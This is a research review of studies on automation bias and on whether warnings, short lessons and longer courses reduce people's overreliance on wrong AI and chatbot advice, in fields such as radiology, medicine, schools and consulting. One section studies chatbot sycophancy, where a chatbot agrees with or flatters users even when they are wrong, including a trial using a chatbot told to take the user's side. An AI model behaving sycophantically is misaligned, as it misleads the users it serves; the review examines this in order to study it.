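Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't solve this. However, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation Bias*, a systematic review of 74 studies with a focus on healthcare, listed training among the measures that can reduce automation bias.

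The two reviews' conclusions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since Skitka's lesson reduced commission errors by a third but left most of them in place. But the 2010 conclusion is too strong if readers take it to mean that training has no effect, and brief instructions and short spells of simulator practice are limited evidence for it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also cites later experiments on cancer-detection software in which what people were told about the software affected how much they over-relied on it.

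### Does expertise protect people?

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

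| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the suggestions were wrong, this group did more than twice as well as the inexperienced group but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The group had only five people, so its exact error rate is uncertain.

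The table probably overstates the harm that wrong suggestions did. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the comparison can't show how well the radiologists would have done alone, and part of the gap must be due to correct suggestions helping them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds that the AI system was simulated, so the results may not carry over to a real product in a clinic.

In a 2026 study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten specialists read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the tool missed, the median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that the specialists looked at these images slightly less closely when they used the tool. But when the tool marked healthy tissue, they correctly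 cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% without it. The harm thus came from omission errors, which Skitka's lesson had failed to reduce. Each category had only 14 cases, so the sizes of these changes are rough.

Pilots made similar mistakes in an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Manzey and colleagues describe. The pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. Accurate advice from a decision aid improved their decisions, but with inaccurate advice they did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

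Experts don't always defer to machines, though. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied screening in which a second reader reviews the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of making the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a human. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. The AI produced more false alarms, so final accuracy was lower with an AI first reader (80.8%) than with a human one (85.0%).

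### What the results predict for AI users

If people treat chatbots as they treated these older aids, they should use fewer wrong answers after a lesson on AI errors, but still use many. The lesson should help less with omissions, such as a side effect missing from a list or an exception missing from a contract summary. Practice with AI errors should work better than a lesson, but users who have practised with invented sources may not become more careful about arithmetic. Professional knowledge of the subject is also unlikely to be enough protection.

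Chatbot users may do worse than the students in the simulators. Those students had accurate instruments in front of them, whereas a chatbot user often has to find an independent source and judge whether to believe it. The students in Berlin also learned a lot from the first missed alarm, but someone who puts an invented statistic in a report may never discover the mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that fluent, confident language could strengthen automation bias, although none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

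In other respects chatbot users have an easier task, because they can usually stop to check an answer, while the students had to keep following a moving target. Parasuraman and Manzey found that competing tasks cause much of the poor monitoring. If the same is true of overreliance on chatbots, training should work better for people who have time to check than for people who use AI because they are in a hurry.

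## Do warnings and short lessons change what users do?

A general warning that AI can make mistakes seems to have little effect on how people use its answers. Longer warnings and short lessons often lower people's trust in AI, but few trials have found that people then accept fewer wrong answers. In one small trial, a lesson mainly made pupils reject more correct answers. Some of the better results come from lessons that told people when the AI was likely to fail.

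### General warnings

Most users already know what a general warning tells them. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking its output said they did so at least some of the time. That figure may well be too high, since people can misremember their own checking, as the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' experiment did. When asked to highlight wording they liked or disliked in sample notices, people disliked general warnings and preferred advice to check the results.

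*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a warning that ChatGPT has used: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The study gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other, and could then change their answer. Students who saw the warning changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

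This is weak evidence about people who trust AI too much. The students kept their own diagnosis about 85% of the time, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The researchers had also written each case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was neither right nor wrong, and a student who followed it was not overrelying. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (an odds ratio of 0.46 to 2.59) that allows for the warning halving the odds that a student changed diagnosis or more than doubling them. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others. The difference may reflect more careful thought, but it could also be chance (p = 0.059).

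An older trial, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), had a more favourable result. Its 419 participants saw 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Six answers were accurate, six contained a subtle invention and six a blatant one, such as describing something white as "a brilliant shade of neon green". For about half the participants, every answer carried a notice that it might contain inaccurate information. They rated the answers containing inventions as less accurate than unwarned participants did, but rated the accurate answers about the same.

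So the warning seems to have helped people tell accurate answers from invented ones, even though it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It may have prompted them to examine the answers more closely, which was easy because judging the answers was their only task. The effect was very small compared with the difference people already saw between accurate and invented answers. Warned participants also clicked "dislike" more often, but were about as willing as the others to share what they had read.

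### Discrediting AI as a source

Explaining why AI makes mistakes lowers trust more than a bare disclaimer does, but it may not make people resist a particular false claim. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total. Participants read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics (the theory that tax cuts for the rich eventually benefit everyone). They then rated how much they agreed with statements on the subject.

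In the first experiment, some participants first read a passage of about 170 words explaining that AI picks up human biases and can produce outright falsehoods. They trusted AI-generated information less than people who hadn't read the passage, but the article influenced their views just as much. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, placed after the article, changed neither trust nor views.

One likely reason is that readers paid little attention to who had written the article, since it influenced them about as much under ChatGPT's name as under a human author's. If people judge a text mainly by whether its arguments sound convincing, discrediting the author won't reduce its influence much.

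The article in the second experiment cited invented experts and statistics, and this time the passage warned that AI tools make up such things. Agreement with the article fell by 0.25 standard deviations, which was not quite significant (p = 0.07). A short correction after the article told readers that some of the article's arguments were misleading and summarised criticisms of the theory. This cut agreement by 0.36 standard deviations. Participants who got both the warning and the correction had views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

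Spearing and colleagues conclude that the correction worked and the warning alone did not. But the difference between the two was not significant either, so a warning that describes the right kind of error may have a modest effect. Corrections also have a practical disadvantage, like the email warnings in the first ETH Zurich trial, because someone else must find the problem first.

### A four-minute lesson for school pupils

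Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson with 36 final-year pupils in Estonia. Nineteen spent about four minutes on a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts words, showed screenshots of its errors and gave tips on using it well. The other 17 read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. Everyone then did eight maths puzzles designed for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a real ChatGPT answer, and half of these answers were wrong. Pupils could use the answer or solve the puzzle themselves.

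Some of the errors were obvious. In a puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted its answer.

| | No lesson (17 pupils) | Lesson (19 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% (38 of 68) | 48.7% (37 of 76) |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% (13 of 68) | 36.8% (28 of 76) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
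| Response criterion, c | −0.51 | −0.15 |
| Correct decisions if the AI is wrong on 50% of tasks | 62.5% | 57.2% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is wrong on 5% of tasks | 79% | 63% |

The small fall in accepted wrong answers was not statistically significant, but the rise in rejected right answers was. Pupils without the lesson accepted 80.9% of the right answers and 55.9% of the wrong ones, which gives:

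d′ = z(0.809) − z(0.559) = 0.874 − 0.148 ≈ 0.73

For pupils who had the lesson, the same calculation gives:

d′ = z(0.632) − z(0.487) = 0.337 + 0.033 ≈ 0.37

The lesson group was therefore more suspicious and, on these figures, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The share of correct decisions to accept or reject an answer fell from 62.5% to 57.2%.

The loss would be much larger with a more accurate AI. Suppose it were wrong on only 5% of tasks and pupils accepted and rejected answers at the same rates as before. They would make about 79% of decisions correctly without the lesson (0.95 × 0.809 + 0.05 × 0.441) and about 63% with it (0.95 × 0.632 + 0.05 × 0.513). In 100 tasks, the lesson would stop pupils from accepting less than one wrong answer on average, while making them reject about 17 more right ones. The lesson would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did about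 47 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, compared with 2.5 times at the trial's error rate. Real users would probably behave somewhat differently with such a reliable assistant, but the example shows that a trial with many planted errors can overstate how useful suspicion is.

These results come from a tiny sample. The lesson could plausibly have reduced acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as 13. It could have increased rejection of right answers by as little as 2 points or as much as 33, and the drop in d′ could easily be due to chance. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds, which probably left a more careful group than average and, if anything, should have made the lesson look better.

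They doubt that the lesson simply put pupils off ChatGPT, because pupils would then have accepted fewer wrong answers too. But pupils did accept slightly fewer, and the trial was too small to rule out a larger fall. Pupils who took longer over wrong answers also rejected more of them, and the same was true of right answers, which suggests general suspicion.

Even when pupils rejected a wrong answer, they often couldn't find a better one. They rejected 69 wrong answers but solved the puzzle correctly in only 22 of those cases. A lesson that teaches people only to doubt the AI will do little for those who can't work out the answer themselves or look it up.

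### Lessons with better results

Puppart and Aru describe two earlier studies that found benefits. In 2021, Chiang and Yin had people read a short text explaining that an AI model performs worse on data unlike its training data, and this significantly reduced overreliance. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Suspicion alone wouldn't reduce underreliance, so this result is some of the best evidence that a short lesson can help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. But earlier experiments of this kind used simulated AI systems, and Puppart and Aru point out that people may trust these differently from ChatGPT.

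In a larger trial, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could teach people which questions to ask ChatGPT. The trial, reported in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, recruited 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched an animation of 3 minutes 40 seconds about the risks of asking ChatGPT health questions, another looked through seven images with the same content, and a control group saw a chart about healthy eating. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

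| Type of question | Control | Images | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk, such as what gout is | 3.89 | 3.90 | 3.94 |
| Higher risk, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for gout | 3.12 | 2.69 | 2.42 |

People who had seen the lesson became warier of the risky questions without losing interest in the safer ones. They also trusted ChatGPT less overall, so lower trust doesn't have to discourage people from using AI where it helps.

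But these are intentions reported straight after a lesson that gave examples of questions to try and to avoid, so some participants may have been repeating what they had just learned. The survey also kept the animation group on the page until the video ended, whereas over half of the training sessions in the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health ended within ten seconds. Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that intentions may not carry over into behaviour and that the lesson might work less well outside a controlled setting.

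The trial also did not measure whether ChatGPT would have answered the risky questions badly. The lesson's advice reflected what the chatbot could do between November 2023 and May 2024. If later versions interpret blood tests well, someone who still follows that advice will miss useful answers.

### Teaching people about sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. It is harder to spot than an invented source because the user already believes what the chatbot confirms. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and mostly did not notice the difference. One participant who did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions. So lessons on sycophancy would at least teach many users something new.

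Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a label is enough to reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner throughout the chat. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also said that this can harm relationships and well-being.

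The label that mentioned only AI had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy labels made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But neither significantly affected how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. These labels had a better chance of working than most warnings because, unlike a general warning, they were relevant throughout the conversation.

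The contrast between perceptions and influence is less clear than the title suggests. Before the study, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. The confidence intervals for the sycophancy labels' effect on people's belief that they were right extend to about 0.20, so a meaningful benefit remains possible. Both labels reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and belief in being right by nearly as much (0.08 or 0.09), which was not. The safer conclusion is that the labels made the chatbot seem slightly less objective and had at most a small effect on people's belief that they were right.

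Training in how to prompt a chatbot tries to get better answers from it instead of making users doubt the ones they get. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, gave 60 people with little chatbot experience several imaginary survival scenarios. In each, participants ranked items alone, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. Halfway through, everyone watched a video that covered sycophancy. Then 32 people learned ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. The other 28 got general advice on writing prompts.

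The special training made the AI much less likely to repeat a user's mistaken choices in the same positions (odds ratio 0.26), but no less likely to include them somewhere in its list. Participants' final rankings didn't improve either, although they tended to be worse the more of the user's errors the AI repeated. The drop in same-position repeats is also uncertain, because on a related measure the AI's rankings had matched those of the specially trained group more closely before the lesson, so some of the later fall may just be a return to normal.

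Because both groups watched the video, the study can't show whether awareness of sycophancy is better than no lesson. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect limited benefits. In its model, talking to a flattering chatbot can make even a perfectly rational user more likely to spiral into a false belief, even when the user knows exactly how the chatbot flatters people. Knowing that a chatbot is biased towards agreement doesn't tell people what an unbiased one would have said. The paper also cites studies in which some users noticed the flattery and became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

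### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured and how often the AI was wrong.

| Trial | How much of the AI's output was wrong | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | Neither right nor wrong | Changes of diagnosis |
| Nahar and colleagues | Two thirds of answers | Ratings of accuracy |
| Spearing and colleagues | Article misleading by design | Agreement with the article's views |
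| Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026 | Sycophantic by design | Belief in being right, willingness to make amends |
| Puppart and Aru | Half of answers | Acceptance of answers |
| Ayre and colleagues | No answers shown | Intention to ask questions |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Varied with the user's own errors | Accuracy of final rankings |

Trust and intentions changed more readily than decisions, probably because saying that one will be careful takes no effort. Only Nahar and colleagues and Puppart and Aru showed people a controlled mix of right and wrong answers, which is necessary to measure directly how well people tell them apart. The two studies had opposite results, but one asked people to judge accuracy and the other asked them to solve a problem. In both, the AI was wrong at least half the time, so neither shows how people would respond to a warning about a system that is nearly always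 right.

The participants also differed in how much they had to gain. The medical students already gave ChatGPT's advice little weight. The Estonian pupils who read the full lesson reported learning little more about the chatbot's limitations than those who read only the introduction. The Australians without a degree seem to have had more to learn. Those in the control group averaged 3.1 out of 5 on a quiz about ChatGPT, compared with 4.1 for those who watched the animation.

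How specific the advice is may matter most. In a review of 18 studies, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while information about where an AI system tends to fail looked more promising. Chiang and Yin's warning about unfamiliar data and the Australian lesson on risky health questions both fit this pattern, as do the descriptions of a system's errors that improved reliance in one of the reviewed studies. The evidence on general warnings is thin, since only three of the 18 studies tested one. In one of these, by Bo and colleagues, a disclaimer reduced overreliance in some conditions but didn't generally make reliance more appropriate. None of the 18 compared how carefully people check different kinds of content, so the review can't show that people who know which answers are risky will focus their checking on those.

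## Do longer courses and more knowledge of AI protect users?

A longer course that includes practice can improve how people work with a chatbot, at least for a couple of days. There is no good evidence yet that it makes them accept fewer wrong answers months later. Doctors who had taken 20 hours of lessons still did much worse when a chatbot's advice contained errors, though nobody knows how they would have done without the lessons. People who already know more about AI aren't consistently better at judging when to rely on it either.

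### A two-hour workshop in a French school

The most encouraging result comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), in which pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school took a two-hour workshop on how chatbots generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. The pupils first discussed flawed answers together. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and either rewrote the prompt or asked the chatbot for more.

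Two days later, these pupils and others who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. None of the practice had involved such problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils didn't know that three of the six prompts were underspecified, meaning they left out information the chatbot needed. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own, and could ask a follow-up question before writing a solution in their own words.

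| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Well-specified prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting an underspecified prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop group accepted significantly fewer weak prompts. It also accepted slightly fewer good prompts, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The workshop's result looks better than that of the four-minute lesson in Estonia, which mainly made pupils reject correct answers.

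It is less clear that the French pupils got better at telling good prompts from weak ones. The workshop group's average sensitivity was higher (a d′ of 0.53 against 0.28), but not significantly (p = 0.15). The workshop pupils also seem to have become more suspicious in general. The acceptance rates in the table give a criterion, c, of about −0.35 for them and −0.62 for the others. Clerc and colleagues report no difference in response bias, but they measured it with β, where ln β = c × d′. When sensitivity is this low, β barely changes even if people become much warier, and on the pooled rates it is about 0.8 in both groups.

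The workshop may have helped more with what to do after noticing a problem. Pupils without it scored about four points lower, out of 20, when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept it, probably because they left out something important. Trained pupils didn't score lower when they replaced a good prompt. Among trained pupils who had accepted a weak prompt, those who asked more follow-up questions wrote answers that scored about five points higher, whereas follow-up questions didn't help the untrained pupils. The Estonian pupils lacked this ability to repair a bad exchange, since they often rejected a wrong answer without finding the right one.

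These results warrant caution. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so one group may already have been better at science. Their analysis treats pupils as independent, although classmates share teachers and habits, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Roughly a quarter of the trained pupils (27) missed the test. Trained pupils had to attend on two days to be counted and untrained pupils on only one, so the trained pupils who were counted may have been slightly more conscientious.

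Spotting a weak prompt is also a different skill from catching a false answer. An underspecified prompt tends to produce something generic or incomplete, and a pupil can see what is missing by comparing the prompt with the exercise sheet, but that comparison won't reveal an invented date. The study came closest to measuring whether pupils could catch false answers when it asked them whether each answer was correct. The workshop group's judgements differed more between good and weak prompts, as they should have. But this comparison includes only the prompts that pupils had chosen to accept, and the two groups accepted different ones. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that the workshop and its tests didn't cover checking facts against outside sources or recognising sycophancy.

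### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Qazi and colleagues directly tested the effect of wrong chatbot answers on doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o's advice along with the usual medical resources. Half the doctors got unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three patients.

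Three other doctors, who didn't know which group was which, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the average scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

Those averages understate the effect of a single piece of bad advice, because half the advice in the second group was sound. If that group did as well as the other on the three sound cases, its score for the leading diagnosis on the flawed cases was about 62% (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). So the errors often misled these doctors, but far from always. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

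The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but it can't show whether the training helped. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), every doctor had to complete the course before the researchers assigned them to a group. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. Measuring the difference would have required giving the same flawed advice to doctors who hadn't taken the course.

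Three critics of the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, object that bad information misleads people whatever its source. On this view, the doctors may not have been especially deferential to AI, and the same errors in a colleague's note might have done as much damage. The trial can't rule this out, because nobody received the errors from another source. The first experiment by Spearing and colleagues gives the objection some support, since a misleading article was about as persuasive when attributed to a human as when attributed to ChatGPT. If the critics are right, lessons about chatbots may matter less than a habit of checking any diagnosis against the patient's symptoms.

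The doctors may also have trusted the chatbot too little. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a related trial in Pakistan, in which 58 AI-trained doctors diagnosed patients with or without a chatbot. Those who could use it scored 71.4% on average, and the rest scored 42.6%. But the chatbot on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they must have ignored or spoiled a lot of good advice. More suspicion would probably have lowered their scores. The paper concludes that AI education is critically needed, but both groups had been trained, so the 29-point difference shows the benefit of having the chatbot rather than the benefit of training.

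In the first trial, doctors who received flawed advice on half their patients still averaged 73.3%, well above the 42.6% that doctors without a chatbot scored in the related trial. The comparison is rough because the two trials had different participants and perhaps cases of different difficulty. Still, it suggests that a course teaching these doctors to avoid the chatbot would have been a mistake.

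Trained doctors can do better than they did in the first trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors again received advice containing errors in three of six cases. Those who also saw a reliability rating for each piece of advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone, so training alone hadn't enabled the doctors to find all of these errors.

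A study of a shorter lesson for medical students left a similar gap in the evidence. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students an introductory lecture on AI's abilities and limits. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same.

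Hayden and colleagues infer that students couldn't reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, which they regard as consistent with automation bias. The ratings are limited evidence for this, because students were asked how much the AI had affected their reasoning, not whether it had improved it, and a student who changed an answer would naturally report being influenced. As in the Pakistani trials, there was no group without the lecture.

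### Consultants who did worse after training

An experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, compared trained and untrained users, and the trained ones made more mistakes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues released the results in 2023 and later published them in a journal as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The title refers to the uneven abilities of AI, which can do one task well and fail at another that seems no harder to a human.

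The experiment involved 758 consultants. About half developed ideas for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 did well. The other 373 advised an imaginary company on which of its three brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong on the first attempt. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

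Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training. The journal article describes the training as an overview of prompt engineering, which means writing good instructions for a chatbot. BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* reports that the training lasted about 30 minutes and consisted of advice, a worked example and a chance to practise with GPT-4. Consultants assigned to the brand case also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and the trainers cautioned them against relying heavily on it for such work.

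| Brand case | No AI | GPT-4 only | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Access to GPT-4 clearly made people more likely to get this case wrong. The evidence that training increased their errors further is weaker. GPT-4 users who received training did almost 11 points worse than those who didn't, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the data are compatible with anything from a very small benefit of training to a loss of about 22 points. A large benefit is very unlikely, even though the training warned about exactly this kind of task.

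BCG suggests that the training may have made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. This is plausible, and it fits with the trained group finishing almost five minutes sooner than the untrained GPT-4 users, but nobody measured confidence in a way that would test it. A simpler possibility is that the half-hour training encouraged people to use GPT-4, since it was mostly about how to get good results from it, and that one cautionary example couldn't outweigh this. In the shoe task, where using GPT-4 was a good idea, the training slightly improved people's work (5.86 out of 10 against 5.68). If the training made people rely on GPT-4 more in general, it would have helped in the shoe task and hurt in the brand task. But no consultant did both tasks, and the brand task was the only one where using GPT-4 was a bad idea, so the experiment can't separate a change in criterion from a change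 in sensitivity.

The consultants' mistakes would also have been hard for a manager to notice. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the arguments of GPT-4 users as more coherent than those of people who worked without it, even among wrong recommendations.

The April 2023 version of GPT-4 is far behind current systems, which might well solve the brand case, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often today's consultants go wrong. The experiment is still relevant because people still have to judge whether their system can do a new task, and a lesson covering both the system's strengths and weaknesses didn't help participants judge this.

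### Do people who know more about AI rely on it better?

Another approach is to compare people who already know different amounts about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft in imagined military situations, with advice from a human or an AI system. They report strong support for their prediction that the relationship between knowledge and reliance is a curve. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most background.

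Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the curve described how a person changes while learning about AI, a short course could be worse than none, because it would turn a wary novice into an overconfident beginner. The consultants who did worse after half an hour of training would fit that account, but the Estonian pupils would not, since their lesson made them warier.

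However, Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different levels of AI background rather than teaching anyone. Their measure of background combined knowledge of AI with familiarity and experience, so someone with a high score may have worked with AI for years and seen it fail many times. A course can teach some of the knowledge but provides little of that experience.

Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study led by Aalto University in Finland, in which 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by four points. People with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their performance less accurately. A second experiment with 452 people found the same pattern.

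This is evidence about self-assessment and only indirectly about overreliance. Someone who thinks they got 18 problems right when they got 14 may have accepted no more wrong answers than other people. But overconfidence could cause overreliance, because people who believe they have done well have little reason to check. Most participants sent only one prompt per problem, often by copying in the question, and then accepted the result.

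How AI literacy was measured may also explain part of the finding. According to Neuroscience News, the most overconfident users were those who considered themselves more AI literate. People who overrate themselves in general would tend to overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test scores, which would produce this correlation even if real knowledge of AI had no effect. Such questionnaires can also be poor predictors of performance. Clerc and colleagues asked the French pupils, among other things, whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and thought its answers reliable, and the questionnaire scores had practically no correlation with how well the pupils did on the science problems (r = 0.01).

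Pitts, Rani and Mildort used a better measure of reliance in *Trust And Reliance On AI In Education*. They had 432 undergraduates predict the output of short Python programs with a chatbot that gave some correct and some deliberately misleading suggestions. In general, students who trusted the chatbot more relied on it less appropriately, and the strength of this relationship depended on their AI literacy and how much they enjoyed thinking hard. This suggests AI literacy matters to how trust turns into reliance, but the researchers only measured literacy, so the study doesn't show that raising it would change anything.

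All of these correlations have the same weakness, which is that people don't acquire knowledge of AI at random. A careful person may be more likely both to read about AI and to check its answers. Someone who has been badly misled by a chatbot may then learn about its flaws, but the bad experience could be what made them cautious. People who know a lot about AI often know programming too, so they may catch a wrong answer about Python because they know Python. Subject knowledge does matter in mammography, where *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that long experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but didn't remove it.

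Researchers can adjust only for those of these differences that they have measured, and a larger sample doesn't solve that problem. With 9,000 participants, Horowitz and Kahn can be fairly sure that a pattern exists in the population, but not that taking a course would change a person's reliance on AI as the pattern suggests.

A correlation between knowledge of AI and lower reliance on it can also be hard to interpret, because whether lower reliance is desirable depends on how good the advice is. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression, some accompanied by a computer's recommendation. The recommendations didn't significantly improve the clinicians' choice of treatment. In a setting like this, a clinician who ignores the computer loses little, whether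 they know its limits well or simply dislike computers. Where the advice is usually right, as in the Pakistani trial of doctors with and without a chatbot, ignoring it would lead to worse decisions.

Experiments that raise AI literacy avoid the problem of who chooses to learn, but they still have to measure the right outcome. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some of the 313 American participants played the part of a language model going through its training. They afterwards reported higher AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4 on the study's scale), a difference of more than half a standard deviation. Yet trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, by 0.43 points among those who did the role-play and 0.37 among those who didn't. The paper suggests that this may be because both groups' materials discussed AI's limitations. If so, hearing about the limitations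 was enough to lower people's trust, and the extra understanding had little effect on it.

### Trials with control groups and delayed tests

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes how to test AI literacy teaching properly. It favours inoculation, which means showing learners misleading output and explaining what is wrong with it, so that they resist similar output later. The paper reports that students tend to accept AI output uncritically at the start of a course and begin to question it after a failure that has consequences for them. It acknowledges that these are a teacher's informal observations. Students might have become more critical anyway as they used AI more.

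The proposed trial would randomly assign people to inoculation, to lessons that only state the facts, or to no teaching. It would record how they actually used AI after a delay, and whether practice with one kind of error protected them against others. The delay matters because the effects of inoculation against misinformation weaken after about 13 days unless people get a reminder. A test two days after a workshop, like the one in France, would be too early to detect similar fading.

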